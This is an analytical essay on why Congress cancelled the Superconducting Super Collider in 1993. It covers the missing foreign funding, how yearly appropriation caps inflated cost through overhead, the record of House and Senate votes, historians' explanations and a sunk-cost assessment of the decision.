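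The Department of Energy needed over $1 billion from Japan because it thought all other countries together could provide $300 million to $500 million at most. Japanese officials told GAO that strong support from both the administration and Congress was a prerequisite for a contribution. They were also studying the collider's scientific merits, feasibility and cost, and whether it could become an international project instead of an American one. GAO concluded that they had not decided largely because of doubt about continued American support.

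Japan had reason to doubt that Congress would keep funding the collider, since any year's appropriation could be the last. Members of Congress, meanwhile, were complaining about the lack of foreign contributions. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cites Japan's Interest in Collider* reported that when President Bush announced Japan's interest in July 1991, the project had just survived votes in both chambers after heated debate over foreign contributions, and Japan had pledged nothing. Japan and Congress were each waiting for the other to commit, and a binding American commitment for several years might have ended the standoff.

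It might also have made no difference. Japan's entire particle physics budget was roughly $210 million in 1987, according to Webre, so most of a $1 billion contribution would have had to come from elsewhere in the Japanese government. The uncertainty of American support gave officials who did not want to find that money a convenient reason to delay.

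## How a yearly spending cap raised the cost and could prevent completion

While Japan and Congress waited for each other, the delay was raising the collider's cost. The Department of Energy told GAO that finishing a year late could add about $400 million. The extra money would not have bought any tunnel or magnets beyond those already planned.

Congress could cause such a delay by providing less money in a given year than the schedule required, even if it never voted against the project.

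### How a smaller sum leads to a larger total

A project spends money on direct work, which is building the machine (digging tunnel and winding magnets, for example), and on overhead, which is the cost of keeping the organization running. Overhead falls much less than direct spending when the work slows down. In its fiscal 1994 request, the Department of Energy listed $66.5 million for managing and administering construction, $36.4 million for the laboratory's general and administrative expenses, and $12.4 million for its own staff overseeing the project.

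In a hypothetical example, a project gets $650 million a year and spends $350 million of it on overhead. That leaves $300 million for direct work, so $1.2 billion of direct work takes four years and the project costs $2.6 billion. If Congress caps the yearly sum at $550 million, a cut of 15 percent, overhead is still $350 million, so direct work falls to $200 million, a cut of one-third. The same work then takes six years, and the two extra years of overhead raise the total to $3.3 billion.

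That example ignores inflation, which slows the work further if the yearly sum stays fixed. With inflation at 4 percent a year, overhead reaches about $426 million after five years. The remaining $124 million buys only what $102 million bought at the start, so the pace of work has halved again. In the twelfth year overhead takes the whole $550 million, and the project stops unfinished.

The Department's staffing plan shows how overhead rises without growth in staff. The Department expected to keep 96 people on the collider every year from fiscal 1994 through 1998. Their cost, including travel, rent and support contracts, was to rise 23 percent, from $12.4 million to $15.3 million.

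Slower work can also be less efficient. The 1987 plan called for ten magnet production lines, each turning out one magnet a day, according to Webre. A manufacturer has to buy the tools for a line however many magnets the line makes. If money runs short, the manufacturer can leave the lines idle part of the time or set up fewer of them and take longer. Both choices raise the fixed cost per magnet. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost* describes the same problem in Air Force weapons programs, where stretch-outs raised costs through delay, extra overhead and inefficient production rates. The Air Force could buy fewer aircraft and still fly the ones it had, whereas the collider needed nearly all its magnets to run.

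The Department had early notice of the risk. A panel that reviewed the conceptual design for the tunnel and buildings found that the schedule was very tight and based on an assumed pattern of yearly funding. It warned that a change in that pattern would greatly affect the schedule and probably the cost.

### The price of one year's shortfall

For fiscal 1993 Congress provided $517 million, $133 million less than the Department had requested. The Department's project director told GAO that the collider would cost about $50 million more if Congress added the $133 million to the next year's appropriation, and that otherwise it would cost $200 million more and probably finish six months late. Each dollar withheld would therefore add about 38 cents to the total cost if Congress restored it the next year, and $1.50 if it did not.

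Making up the missing $133 million was difficult because the schedule already called for a large increase. The baseline assumed $723 million in federal money for fiscal 1994, 40 percent more than Congress had just provided. Adding the shortfall brought that to $856 million. In January 1993 Energy Secretary Watkins asked Congress for still more, saying it would take $1.2 billion in fiscal 1994 to hold the cost increase to $50 million and the delay to three months. The additional $350 million or so matches what the Department had hoped to get from foreign governments in 1993 and 1994.

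Congress would have had to more than double the appropriation to undo one year's cut and replace the foreign money. The administration requested $640 million.

### The laboratory's projections

The laboratory had studied level federal funding and found that, with a cap of $650 million a year, the collider would take 18 months longer than the baseline and cost $570 million more in as-spent dollars. That is $380 million for each year of delay, close to the Department's general figure of $400 million.

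GAO then asked the laboratory to test a cap of $550 million a year. In *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule*, Rezendes (1993) told a House committee that the laboratory could not complete the project at all under that cap. After fiscal 2000, overhead and the loss of buying power would consume most of the money. The laboratory's general manager doubted that the project could ever finish on much less than $650 million a year, because the schedule would stretch out indefinitely.

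Both caps were higher than the $517 million that Congress provided for fiscal 1993, its largest appropriation for the collider up to then. If Congress had kept providing that amount, members could have voted for the project every year without ever getting a working machine.

Construction spending rises and then falls, so a yearly sum that was enough in 1993 would not have been enough later. In the 1987 plan, funding from all sources was to climb from $363 million in fiscal 1989 to $946 million in fiscal 1994, then fall to $255 million in 1996. The 1991 baseline moved the peak to fiscal 1994 through 1997, when the Department of Energy expected to spend more than half the construction money. A level cap would have held spending down in those years and pushed work past the planned completion date, so the project would have kept paying overhead for longer.

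### The 1993 stretch-out

In his first budget, President Clinton planned to spend less than $650 million a year on the collider from fiscal 1994 through 1997. The Department said the purpose was to reduce spending on the project from fiscal 1994 through 1998.

| Fiscal year | Planned federal funding |
|---|---|
| 1994 | $640 million |
| 1995 | $551 million |
| 1996 | $570 million |
| 1997 | $591 million |
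| 1998 | $812 million |
| 1999 to completion | Whatever completion required |

The Department expected this stretch-out to add three years and $2 billion, plus or minus 20 percent, which was more than a third of the comparable growth in the price since 1987. The estimated total rose within five weeks, without any change in the machine's design. On 14 January 1993, Watkins put it at $8.299 billion. By 19 February, the new administration had a "back of an envelope" estimate of $10 billion, as AIP's FYI reported in *New Budget Starting to Come Into Focus* (1993).

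The $2 billion is more than the $1.2 billion that the Department's own rule of thumb, $400 million a year, would suggest for three years. The stretch-out may have cost more per year because it cut funding during the peak, when the project planned to make magnets and dig tunnel at full speed. For example, the full-rate production contract for the main dipole magnets was due in fiscal 1995, the year with the lowest funding in the plan. But the Department had not worked out the details, and in its request it marked both the new total and completion date as to be determined.

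Part of the $2 billion increase was inflation. About $6.4 billion of the baseline remained to be spent after fiscal 1993. Spending all of it three years later, with inflation at 4 percent, would have added about $800 million. The stretch-out would have delayed much of the spending by less than three years, so inflation probably added less than that. By this rough calculation, more than half of the increase was overhead and inefficiency, which would have used up real labor and materials.

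The sums planned for 1995 through 1997 were close to the cap under which the laboratory had found it could not finish, and the plan depended on much larger sums later. The Department's project director had asked the laboratory for a new cost and schedule, telling it to assume that after fiscal 1998 it would receive whatever it needed to finish at the end of 2002. Rezendes pointed out that this assumption guaranteed a favorable answer. He testified that if Congress instead held funding at the 1995 to 1997 level, "costs may increase indefinitely and the project may never be completed."

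Watkins had put the remaining federal cost at $5.5 billion if no more foreign money came. The stretch-out would have added $2 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion, of which the plan provided about $3.2 billion through fiscal 1998. The remaining $4.3 billion would have come due in a little over four years, at about $1 billion a year, nearly twice the average for 1995 through 1997. Future Congresses would have had to approve it. Rezendes thought the assumption of such funding could prove unrealistic unless the deficit shrank markedly.

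Nobody replaced the $2 billion estimate before the project ended. The Department had promised a new baseline by the end of September 1993, but by then it did not expect to have one until the following spring, according to *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (AIP FYI, 1993). A 75-person review committee spent less than three weeks on the project that July. It found $1.5 billion in potential cost increases and a likely delay of about one year, but did not have time to examine the effect of the reduced funding. When the House cast its final vote in October, members still had only a rough idea of how much the administration's funding reductions would add to the project's total cost.

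### The smallest yearly sum that can finish the work

A simple model shows why the difference between $550 million and $650 million could matter so much. Let *F* be the yearly sum, fixed in dollars. Let *H* be the yearly overhead in today's prices, and let *r* be the inflation rate. After *t* years, overhead has risen to *H*e^(*rt*), so the amount left for direct work is *F* − *H*e^(*rt*). Dividing by e^(*rt*) converts this to today's prices:

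direct work per year = *F*e^(−*rt*) − *H*

This shrinks every year and reaches zero when *t* = ln(*F*/*H*)/*r*. Adding up all the direct work until that moment gives the most that the project can ever do:

*W* = [*F* − *H* − *H* ln(*F*/*H*)] / *r*

If the remaining direct work is more than *W*, the project will never finish, however many years Congress keeps paying.

The table again uses invented figures, with overhead of $350 million and inflation of 4 percent. The last two columns show what it takes to do direct work worth $1 billion at today's prices. The total spent is not adjusted for inflation.

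| Yearly sum | Most direct work possible | Time to do $1 billion of work | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | $0.30 billion | Never | No limit |
| $550 million | $1.05 billion | 8.8 years | $4.8 billion |
| $650 million | $2.08 billion | 4.0 years | $2.6 billion |
| $850 million | $4.74 billion | 2.2 years | $1.8 billion |

Raising the cap by 18 percent, from $550 million to $650 million, doubles the work the project can complete. The money left after overhead starts at $300 million a year instead of $200 million, and runs out after about fifteen years instead of eleven. Under the $550 million cap, the first half of the $1 billion takes three years and the second half takes almost six.

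If the yearly sum in the model started at $550 million and rose with prices, the money for direct work would keep its value, and the project would finish $1 billion of work in five years. Overhead would still make slow work cost more than fast work, but any amount of work would eventually get done. In the model, completion becomes impossible only when the sum is fixed in dollars. The amounts planned for 1995 through 1997 rose by about 3.5 percent a year, which roughly kept up with inflation, so Rezendes's warning applies most clearly to a case in which Congress froze the amount.

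Inflation of 4 percent a year is a reasonable guess for the collider. The 1991 baseline added $1.28 billion, or 21 percent, for inflation to $6.12 billion of costs in 1990 prices. If the average dollar was to be spent about five years after 1990, that is close to 4 percent a year.

The overhead figure is harder to justify. The laboratory projected an 18-month delay at $650 million a year and no completion at $550 million. The delay meant finishing around March 2001, seven and a half years after October 1993. To reproduce both results, overhead in the model has to be at least about $270 million a year, more than twice the roughly $115 million that the Department listed for management and administration in fiscal 1994. The difference could be other costs that continue when work slows, such as paying engineers who are waiting for parts or contractors' crews on standby. The laboratory's projection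 could also have depended on things a one-line formula cannot represent.

### How far managers could adapt

A Department official objected that the laboratory's projections assumed it would not change how it built the collider. He told GAO that managers could, within limits, restructure the work if they knew that less money was coming. The project director agreed that this was possible up to a point, but said that funding could fall too low to complete the project. The Department and GAO therefore both accepted that the project needed some minimum level of funding, though they disagreed about what it was.

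Experience with military aircraft supports the objection. GAO's *Aircraft Unit Costs* examines how the price of each plane changed when the services bought fewer per year. Its figures cover only short-term, unexpected changes, and it notes that contractors can substantially limit the price increase if they can plan for the change and are willing to cut overhead.

According to the model, cutting overhead could help a great deal. With a yearly sum of $550 million, reducing overhead from $350 million to $300 million raises the most work possible from $1.05 billion to $1.70 billion. A project near its minimum gains more from this 14 percent cut than from almost anything else its managers can do. The Department made its $2 billion estimate before the laboratory had replanned its tasks and staffing, so the estimate may have been too high.

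But the official's argument depended on managers knowing the sum in advance, and they did not. Congress settled the fiscal 1993 appropriation on 24 September 1992, a week before the year began. A laboratory that expects $650 million and gets $517 million has already hired people and signed contracts for the larger amount. It also cannot tell whether the cut is permanent. If it lays off its magnet engineers and Congress restores the money, it has to hire and train new ones.

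Rearranging the work could also move costs elsewhere. The head of the laboratory's magnet division wanted to keep to a fast production schedule, which he considered the cheapest way to make magnets, even though the tunnel would not be ready. That schedule would have left hundreds of magnets waiting for installation, and the baseline included no money to store them. Deferring parts of the detectors would have moved their cost into a later budget.

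The formula leaves out several other things that affected the collider. Overhead would have grown as the project advanced, because each finished injector would have needed people and electricity while the main ring was being built. Texas had tied its contributions to the rate of federal funding, so a federal cut could slow the state's money too. The amount of remaining work could also rise, and every overrun raised the amount Congress had to provide each year for the collider to be finished. With the invented overhead of $350 million, a $550 million cap can just complete $1.05 billion of work. Adding the review committee's $1.5 billion in possible increases would raise the minimum yearly sum to about $690 million. The real effect would have been smaller, because not all of the $1.5 billion is direct work.

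## How repeated votes ended the project

The House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 in June 1989 to start building the collider, and 282 to 143 in October 1993 to shut the project down. Members had voted on its funding every year in between, and each vote gave opponents a chance to stop it.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | Begin construction | 331 | 92 |
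| 17 June 1992 | House | Remove the construction money | 181 | 232 |
| 24 June 1993 | House | Cut the budget to shutdown costs | 150 | 280 |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | Kill the project | 57 | 42 |
| 19 October 1993 | House | Send the bill back with orders to terminate | 143 | 282 |

### The Senate's rescue in 1992

The 1989 vote provided $110 million for construction. Mervis reports in *House Vote On SSC Construction Funds Seen As Major Step* that supporters welcomed it as Congress's first tangible commitment.

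Three years later Dennis Eckart, an Ohio Democrat, proposed cutting $450 million for the collider from the fiscal 1993 bill and leaving $34 million to close it down. The House had debated a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget a week earlier, and Eckart told its supporters that this was a chance to "put our votes where our voices were", the Los Angeles Times reported. His proposal passed by 232 to 181. Some accounts give 231 votes in favor, but the roll-call database Voteview lists 232 (*Key Vote 102nd Congress > House > Vote 621*).

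The Senate kept the collider and prevailed in the final bill that September, so the project got another year of funding even though most voting members of the House had tried to end it in June. One likely reason is that the collider's money was in a bill full of local projects, and members who disliked the collider still wanted the rest of the bill. The following year's version, the *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1994* (1993), lists river, harbor and flood works in more than 20 states, down to $40,000 for Sauk Lake in Minnesota.

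J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana also supported the collider in the Senate, where he chaired both the energy committee and the appropriations subcommittee that handled the project. He had once opposed it. The historian Daniel Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that Johnston became an ally after General Dynamics committed to making the magnets at a factory in Hammond, Louisiana.

### The House insists in 1993

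On 24 June 1993, Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, proposed cutting the collider's budget by $400 million and using the rest for shutdown costs. The House agreed by 280 to 150, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The Senate again refused to end the project.

The House and Senate then had to negotiate. Opponents asked that the House's negotiators defend its position, but the negotiators came from the Appropriations Committee, where the collider's supporters were strong. They kept the critics out of the conference and agreed to the full $640 million.

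The House took up that agreement on 19 October. John Myers of Indiana, a Republican who supported the collider, wanted to return the bill to the negotiators without saying what they should change. To do so he needed the House to end debate and rule out amendments, and it refused by 264 to 159. Slattery could then move to return the bill with an instruction to terminate the collider. His motion passed by 282 to 143. These procedures, which the American Institute of Physics' *Back to the Precipice* (1993) called complex, let members reject the collider and keep their water projects.

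The new fiscal year was almost three weeks old, and the Department of Energy had about one day of stopgap funding left. Johnston said the House was wrong, "but they have a right to be wrong". On 21 October, Slattery and his Republican partner, Sherwood Boehlert of New York, joined the negotiators in the Capitol. After two hours, the conference ended the collider project and assigned the $640 million to closing it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *It's Over* (1993).

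The House approved the revised bill on 26 October. The Senate followed the next day by 89 to 11, as the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reported. Senators were voting on the whole bill, and the House had shown that it would not pass one that kept the collider, so the count does not mean that most of the 57 senators who had supported the project four weeks earlier had changed their minds. The law gives 28 October 1993 as the date President Clinton signed it, though accounts disagree.

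### Why support fell

In the House, 78 percent of voting members supported the collider in 1989, 44 percent in June 1992 and 34 percent in October 1993. More than three-quarters of the decline came before the November 1992 election, which brought in a large class of new members.

Many people, including Johnston, blamed the House freshmen for the defeat. Of the 113 freshmen who voted in October, 81 opposed the collider, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993). Many had campaigned on cutting spending and knew little about the project. But Kevles points out that longer-serving members also voted against it, by 200 to 111. (His 200 and the 81 freshmen make 281 votes against, one short of the official count.) If the freshmen had split as their colleagues did, about eight votes would have changed sides, and the collider would still have lost by more than 100.

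A 1990 law had capped the government's discretionary spending, which includes research, and Congress could not use savings from defense to exceed the cap. The collider needed a steep increase in funding for construction, which meant less money for other programs under the same cap. Under pressure from the budget deficit, the Congress that canceled the collider also ended a rocket motor program and subsidies for honey and wool. A spokesman for the laboratory conceded that the project had become a symbol of deficit cutting.

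Opponents disagreed about what to do with the savings. Some wanted a smaller budget, while others objected to paying for a collider when Congress was cutting Medicare, vaccination and education. Kevles found that the opponents were a coalition of conservatives and, in greater proportion, liberals. The party totals do not show this division, since only about a third of each party's voting members supported the collider in October. All the opponents could cite the rising price, the reports of bad management and the lack of foreign money.

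Most members had little reason to resist those arguments for the sake of jobs at home. In 1987 more than half the states had taken steps to compete for the site, so supporters could appeal to many members who hoped to win it. After Texas won, the benefits became much narrower. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported 8,500 contracts with researchers and universities in 43 states, worth a little over $100 million in total, or roughly $12,000 each. The large purchasing contracts went mostly to Texas, California, Illinois, New York and Massachusetts. Slattery told the House that most states would pay far more for the collider than they got back.

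House support for the collider was less concentrated than Boehlert suggested when he joked that its defenders came from Texas, Louisiana and perhaps California. The American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 143 votes for the project, including 27 from Texas's 30-member delegation, six from Louisiana and 18 from California. Almost two-thirds of the supporters came from other states, but only 29 percent of voting members outside Texas supported the project.

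The choice of site cannot explain the whole decline in support, because the House approved construction by 331 to 92 seven months after the Department of Energy announced that it had chosen Texas. But that choice probably left the collider with less protection when other problems arose.

The end of the Cold War weakened the case for the collider. For decades, particle physicists had benefited from the belief that their field might produce something of military importance, and that the United States should find it before the Soviet Union did. According to a GAO report that a senator presented to Congress in May 1993, the collider had no direct bearing on national security. Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, told the Senate that he would have been willing to keep funding it if the country had still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union.

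The collider also had less help from the White House under President Clinton. President Bush, whose home was in Texas, had supported the project strongly. Clinton endorsed it but was less active, and in October his staff were busy with a trade agreement and health care.

The effect of anger at the appropriators is harder to judge. Boehlert told members before the October vote that the question was whether a few negotiators could override them. Yet opponents gained only two votes between June and October, and supporters lost seven. Excluding the critics therefore seems to have changed few opinions about the collider. It may have done more to make members insist on an opinion they already held, which they had not done in 1992. By refusing to bargain, supporters also lost whatever chance they had of a smaller appropriation.

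### The odds of surviving every vote

A project that would probably win any single vote can still fail if it has to win many. If the chance of approval is *p* each year and the votes are independent, the chance of passing *n* votes in a row is *pⁿ*. Under its 1991 baseline, the collider needed 12 yearly appropriations, from fiscal 1988, when its separate account began, through fiscal 1999. The 1993 stretch-out would have raised the number to about 15.

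| Chance of approval each year | Chance of surviving 4 votes | 12 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 96 percent | 89 percent | 86 percent |
| 95 percent | 81 percent | 54 percent | 46 percent |
| 90 percent | 66 percent | 28 percent | 21 percent |
| 80 percent | 41 percent | 7 percent | 4 percent |

A project with a 95 percent chance of surviving each annual vote has about a 54 percent chance of surviving 12 of them. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving all 12, it needs a better than 99 percent chance each time. Lengthening the schedule lowers each year's spending but adds votes. At 95 percent per vote, three more years reduce the chance of completion from 54 to 46 percent.

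These odds matter more for an indivisible project. Suppose Congress pays for a research grant program and a collider in 12 equal annual installments, each with a 95 percent chance of approval, and the first refusal ends the program for good. Each program receives 8.7 installments on average. The grant program therefore produces about 73 percent of the planned research on average, but the collider has only a 54 percent chance of producing anything. If the chance of approval is 90 percent a year, the gap between the money spent and the chance of a working collider is wider, because Congress spends 54 percent of the money on average and the collider has a 28 percent chance of being finished.

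The calculation's weak point is that it assumes the votes are independent. Most members who vote one year vote again the next, usually with the same districts and similar opinions. If a project is equally likely to have strong support, with a 99 percent chance at each vote, or weaker support, with a 91 percent chance, its overall chance of passing the first vote is still 95 percent, but its chance of passing all 12 rises from 54 to 60 percent. If Congress never changed its mind, any project that passed the first vote would pass the rest, so the chance of passing all 12 would be 95 percent.

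Members' opinions do change, however, and about a quarter of the House was new in 1993. Twelve annual appropriations span at least six Congresses. A close vote also changes the odds in the next one. After June 1992, nobody could reasonably have given the collider a 95 percent chance of being funded the following year, and early in 1993 people in Washington were calling its survival doubtful.

### Growing investment did not protect the collider

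Repeated votes ended the project, but GAO had forecast on 9 April 1992 that each successful vote would make the next one easier. It therefore urged Congress to secure the foreign money and consider making funds conditional on a proper cost control system.

Ten weeks later, when Congress had appropriated about $1 billion, the House voted to end the project. By October 1993 spending, including the Texas money, had reached about $2 billion, and House support had fallen by another ten points. Support in the House, which decided the project's fate, fell as the investment grew. This one cancellation cannot prove GAO wrong, because GAO was describing a likelihood, and the Senate supported the project until the House forced a decision.

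Past spending makes a project easier to defend when it reduces the cost to complete, but the collider's cost to complete rose even as construction went on. When Congress approved construction in 1989, the whole project was expected to cost $5.9 billion. By the October 1993 vote, $2 billion had been spent and the remaining cost was roughly $8 billion to $9 billion, even without the items that GAO had added to the baseline.

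Construction was also supposed to win the project more supporters. It did in Texas and Louisiana, where Johnston's conversion is the clearest example, but the small research contracts spread across other states evidently did not win enough.

### The space station as a test

On 23 June 1993, the House kept NASA's space station, another expensive project that depended on yearly appropriations, by one vote. The next day it rejected the collider by 130 votes.

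Yearly funding did not by itself end a large project. The American Institute of Physics' *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) also gives the previous year's station vote, which allows a rough comparison. The 1993 station vote was on an authorization and the collider vote was on an appropriation, so they are not exactly alike.

| Project | House support, 1992 | House support, June 1993 | Change |
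|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 57 percent | 50 percent | Down 7 points |
| Collider | 44 percent | 35 percent | Down 9 points |

Both projects lost support at about the same rate, which suggests that most of the collider's loss that year came from growing opposition to expensive projects in general. The station started 13 points ahead and needed almost all of that lead to survive.

Jobs account for part of the lead, since the station supported far more of them, in more places. A collider spokesman said his project was large enough to be visible but not large enough for its jobs to outweigh the case for ending it. Giudice, a CERN physicist who thinks the station's scientific justification was rather weak, says its existing agreements with foreign governments also helped it. The collider had no comparable partners who would have objected to its cancellation.

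The one-vote margin also shows how narrowly a project can survive a yearly vote, since one member changing sides would have reversed the result. NASA could still have recovered, as the collider had in 1992, but only by winning in the Senate and in the separate vote on its appropriation.

### What historians blame

Kevles, writing in 1995, attributes the cancellation mainly to the end of the Cold War and weak local support. He argues that Congress tolerates large expenditures that serve a high national purpose, especially when important local interests support them, and that by 1993 the collider lacked both. He thinks the freshmen and the missing foreign money mattered much less. He notes that Congress had never been consistent about foreign partners, since it wanted their money but not to give them jobs or technology.

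Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, also emphasized the end of the Cold War, which he connected to pressure to reduce deficits and new priorities in science policy. He later changed his emphasis. In their history of the collider, *Tunnel Visions* (2015), Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb estimated that building in Texas instead of next to Fermilab added about $2 billion for buildings, equipment and people. In an article adapted in part from the book, Riordan (2016) concluded that the project was too large and expensive for one nation to pursue mainly by itself.

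He says that documents released in 2014 convinced him. In early 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly because the letter might suggest that the collider mattered more to the United States than Japanese aid to Russia. The White House never sent the letter. The episode shows where the collider stood among the administration's priorities, although Japan might have refused even a direct request from Clinton.

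Size alone does not easily explain the cancellation, since the space station was also huge and survived. Riordan's argument is stronger as a claim about size relative to political support. A few thousand particle physicists could not win billions of dollars without powerful allies, who had their own aims. Texans, for example, wanted jobs, which let opponents present the collider as a local favor. Riordan thinks a machine half as powerful, or an extension of Fermilab costing about $1 billion, would probably have survived.

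Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, blamed bureaucracy. Giudice quotes him as saying that the Department of Energy's micromanagement and constant outside reviews discouraged necessary technical changes and distorted decisions. In 2001, the American Physical Society reported the views of speakers who also blamed poor management and divisions among physicists.

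None of these accounts makes yearly funding the main cause, but Riordan considers it a contributing cause because shortfalls led to delays and added costs. He thinks an established laboratory such as Fermilab could have coped better, because its engineers could have worked on something else when money was short. Hoke reports in *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists* that the funding fight had become almost an annual event and was itself disrupting work at the Super Collider laboratory.

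Riordan contrasts this with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. The LHC never faced a yearly vote on its survival, and CERN's governing council dealt with a large overrun in 2001 without ending the project. The comparison suggests that the way the LHC was funded helped it survive, but the project also had an existing tunnel, an experienced staff and firm backing from more than 20 countries, so funding alone cannot explain its survival.

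### Cause or occasion

Yearly funding gave a hostile House the chance to cancel the collider in 1992 and again in 1993. It also helped cause the cancellation, because it determined how many votes the opponents needed.

If Congress had provided the full $5.9 billion in 1989, the Department of Energy would still have held money for construction in 1993, and opponents would have had to pass a law to take it back. They had enough votes in the House but only 42 out of 99 in the Senate. Clinton, who had asked for $640 million to continue the work, could also have vetoed the law, and overriding him would have required two-thirds of both chambers. With the same members holding the same opinions, the collider would almost certainly have survived the year.

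Because Congress funded the project one year at a time, a majority in one chamber could end it if that majority was willing to hold up the rest of the spending bill. The House was unwilling to do so in 1992, and the Senate kept the project funded. When the House became willing in 1993, the Senate agreed within days to end the project.

Yearly funding also helped create the opposition, though to a smaller extent. Funding shortfalls and the stretched-out schedule caused much of the price increase, which opponents then cited as a reason to stop. Yearly funding had much less to do with the deficit or the end of the Cold War, and nothing to do with how many states stood to gain from the project. The collider would still have lost much of its support in Congress if it had been funded for several years at a time.

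Even if Congress had provided the full $5.9 billion at the start, the collider might not have been safe for long. The money would have run out before the machine was complete, and the Department of Energy would have had to ask for several billion dollars more, perhaps from a Congress even less friendly than that of 1993, though by then far more of the ring would have been built. Congress might also have refused to provide $5.9 billion at the start. In 1988 it declined to fund even the first year of construction, and the 331 members who voted yes in 1989 were approving only $110 million.

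## Whether Congress was right to stop

By October 1993 about $2 billion had gone into the collider. That money could not be recovered whether Congress continued or stopped, so it was a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. Congress had reason to continue only if the expected benefit of a finished collider exceeded the remaining cost of completing it.

### The cost of finishing

Subtracting the $2 billion from GAO's total of $11.05 billion to $11.85 billion leaves roughly $9 billion to $10 billion to complete the collider, before any further increases. Rezendes counted only $1.6 billion as invested by the end of September 1993, which would make the remaining cost larger. The $9 billion to $10 billion is in as-spent dollars, spread over about nine years. At 4 percent inflation, that equals about $7.4 billion to $8.1 billion in 1993 prices.

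The Department of Energy later estimated the cost of the shutdown at $568 million, so finishing the collider would have cost about $8.5 billion to $9.3 billion more than closing it down. Congress saved nothing in the first year. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, a leading opponent, said he would rather spend the $640 million on the root causes of crime, the Los Angeles Times reported, but the bill before him allocated it to closing out the collider's contracts.

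Running costs weaken the case for finishing the collider. At $317 million a year in 1991 dollars, twenty years of operation would have cost another $6.3 billion, which has to be subtracted from the benefit used in the test.

The expected benefit also depends on the chance that the collider would be finished. A yes vote in October 1993 funded only one more year of construction, and any later Congress could still have stopped the project. Suppose that a finished collider was worth $12 billion and needed nine more yearly payments of $1 billion. If every later vote was certain to pass, continuing had a net value of $3 billion. If each of the eight later votes had a 95 percent chance of passing, the expected net value falls to about $0.6 billion. At 90 percent, continuing has an expected loss of about $1 billion. A member who wanted the collider could therefore have had good reason to vote against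 it if later Congresses seemed likely to cancel it.

### Senator Johnston's appeal

Johnston disagreed on the day the Senate passed the final bill. "Ten years into this project, three presidents, $2 billion, 10,000 employees," he said, and all of a sudden the country was losing its nerve. This doesn't justify spending another $9 billion, because the country would have spent the same ten years and $2 billion even if the collider had turned out to be worthless.

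Past work matters where it reduces the work that remains. Someone who valued the collider at $10 billion would have refused to start it for $11 billion, but could still have been right to finish it for $9 billion. But the cost to complete already reflects that saving, so Johnston could not count the $2 billion again. Conversely, someone who valued the collider at $7 billion could have voted to start it in 1989, when the whole machine was supposed to cost $5.9 billion, and to stop it in 1993, without being inconsistent.

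Johnston also said that the country was losing the purposefulness that makes a great power, and this part of his appeal holds up better. In June, Clinton (1993) had told the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, in *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider*, that abandoning the project would signal a retreat from American leadership in basic science. A reputation for finishing projects is useful because foreign governments contribute more readily to a project they expect to survive, and engineers are more willing to move their families for one. Damage to that reputation lies in the future, so it should be included in the test.

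Nobody estimated how large the damage would be. A reputation for finishing everything also does harm, because it encourages people to propose projects that should never start.

### What a finished collider was worth

Steven Weinberg, a theorist who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in physics, made the strongest scientific case for the collider. According to Kevles, he told Congress and the public that physicists were "desperate" for the machine because they were "stuck" in their progress toward a final theory, which would account for all the known forces and particles. Weinberg also held that other branches of science rest on the deeper laws of particle physics. If so, even excellent research in those branches could not replace the collider.

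Clinton conceded in his letter that the most important benefits might not be known for a generation. He also cited nearer ones, including better superconductors for industry and medicine, and jobs and training for thousands of young engineers and scientists. These are weaker reasons to finish. Engineers had already done much of the magnet development by 1993, so part of the superconductor benefit would remain if the project was canceled. The $9 billion would pay for the jobs, and the same money would have employed people elsewhere.

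Leon Lederman, a former director of Fermilab, was franker about the motive. He told congressional hearings that the main justification was intellectual curiosity, though he too pointed to practical by-products. In *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism*, he remarked that requiring unanimity would have killed every major project in history, including the pyramids and the Panama Canal. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks disagreement settles the matter, but it is not a reason to value this project above another.

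In the House, Boehlert said of the collider that "the benefits are distant, theoretical, and limited", while the costs were immediate and rising. Some physicists raised a deeper objection, about what else the money could do. Philip Anderson had won a Nobel Prize for work on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. In *The Case Against the SSC*, he said he opposed the project only insofar as it competed for resources that he thought other fields needed more. He pointed out that physicists did not yet understand what drives high-temperature superconductors or what makes a snowflake, and that high-energy physics would never directly help with such problems.

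Weinberg and Anderson testified at the same congressional hearings in 1987. *Anderson 90th* quotes Weinberg naming Anderson as the chief of the physicists who were unhappy about the pretensions of particle physics. Anderson told Congress in 1989 that the laws governing solids were as fundamental as those governing particles, and that his own field had produced far more economic benefit per dollar. By his account, high-energy physics received about ten times as much federal money per researcher as other fields of physics.

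James Krumhansl, the president-elect of the American Physical Society, also testified in 1987 that the collider would drain money from other worthwhile research. James Sethna, a colleague at Cornell, later said that Krumhansl valued the collider's science highly, but not "a thousand times more than other fields of science".

Condensed-matter physicists particularly resented the claims about by-products. A deputy energy secretary had told a congressional committee that work on the collider's magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for research on a precursor of the laser, answered that the technique would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed". The critics seem to have been right on this point, and the exaggeration probably hurt the supporters' more serious arguments.

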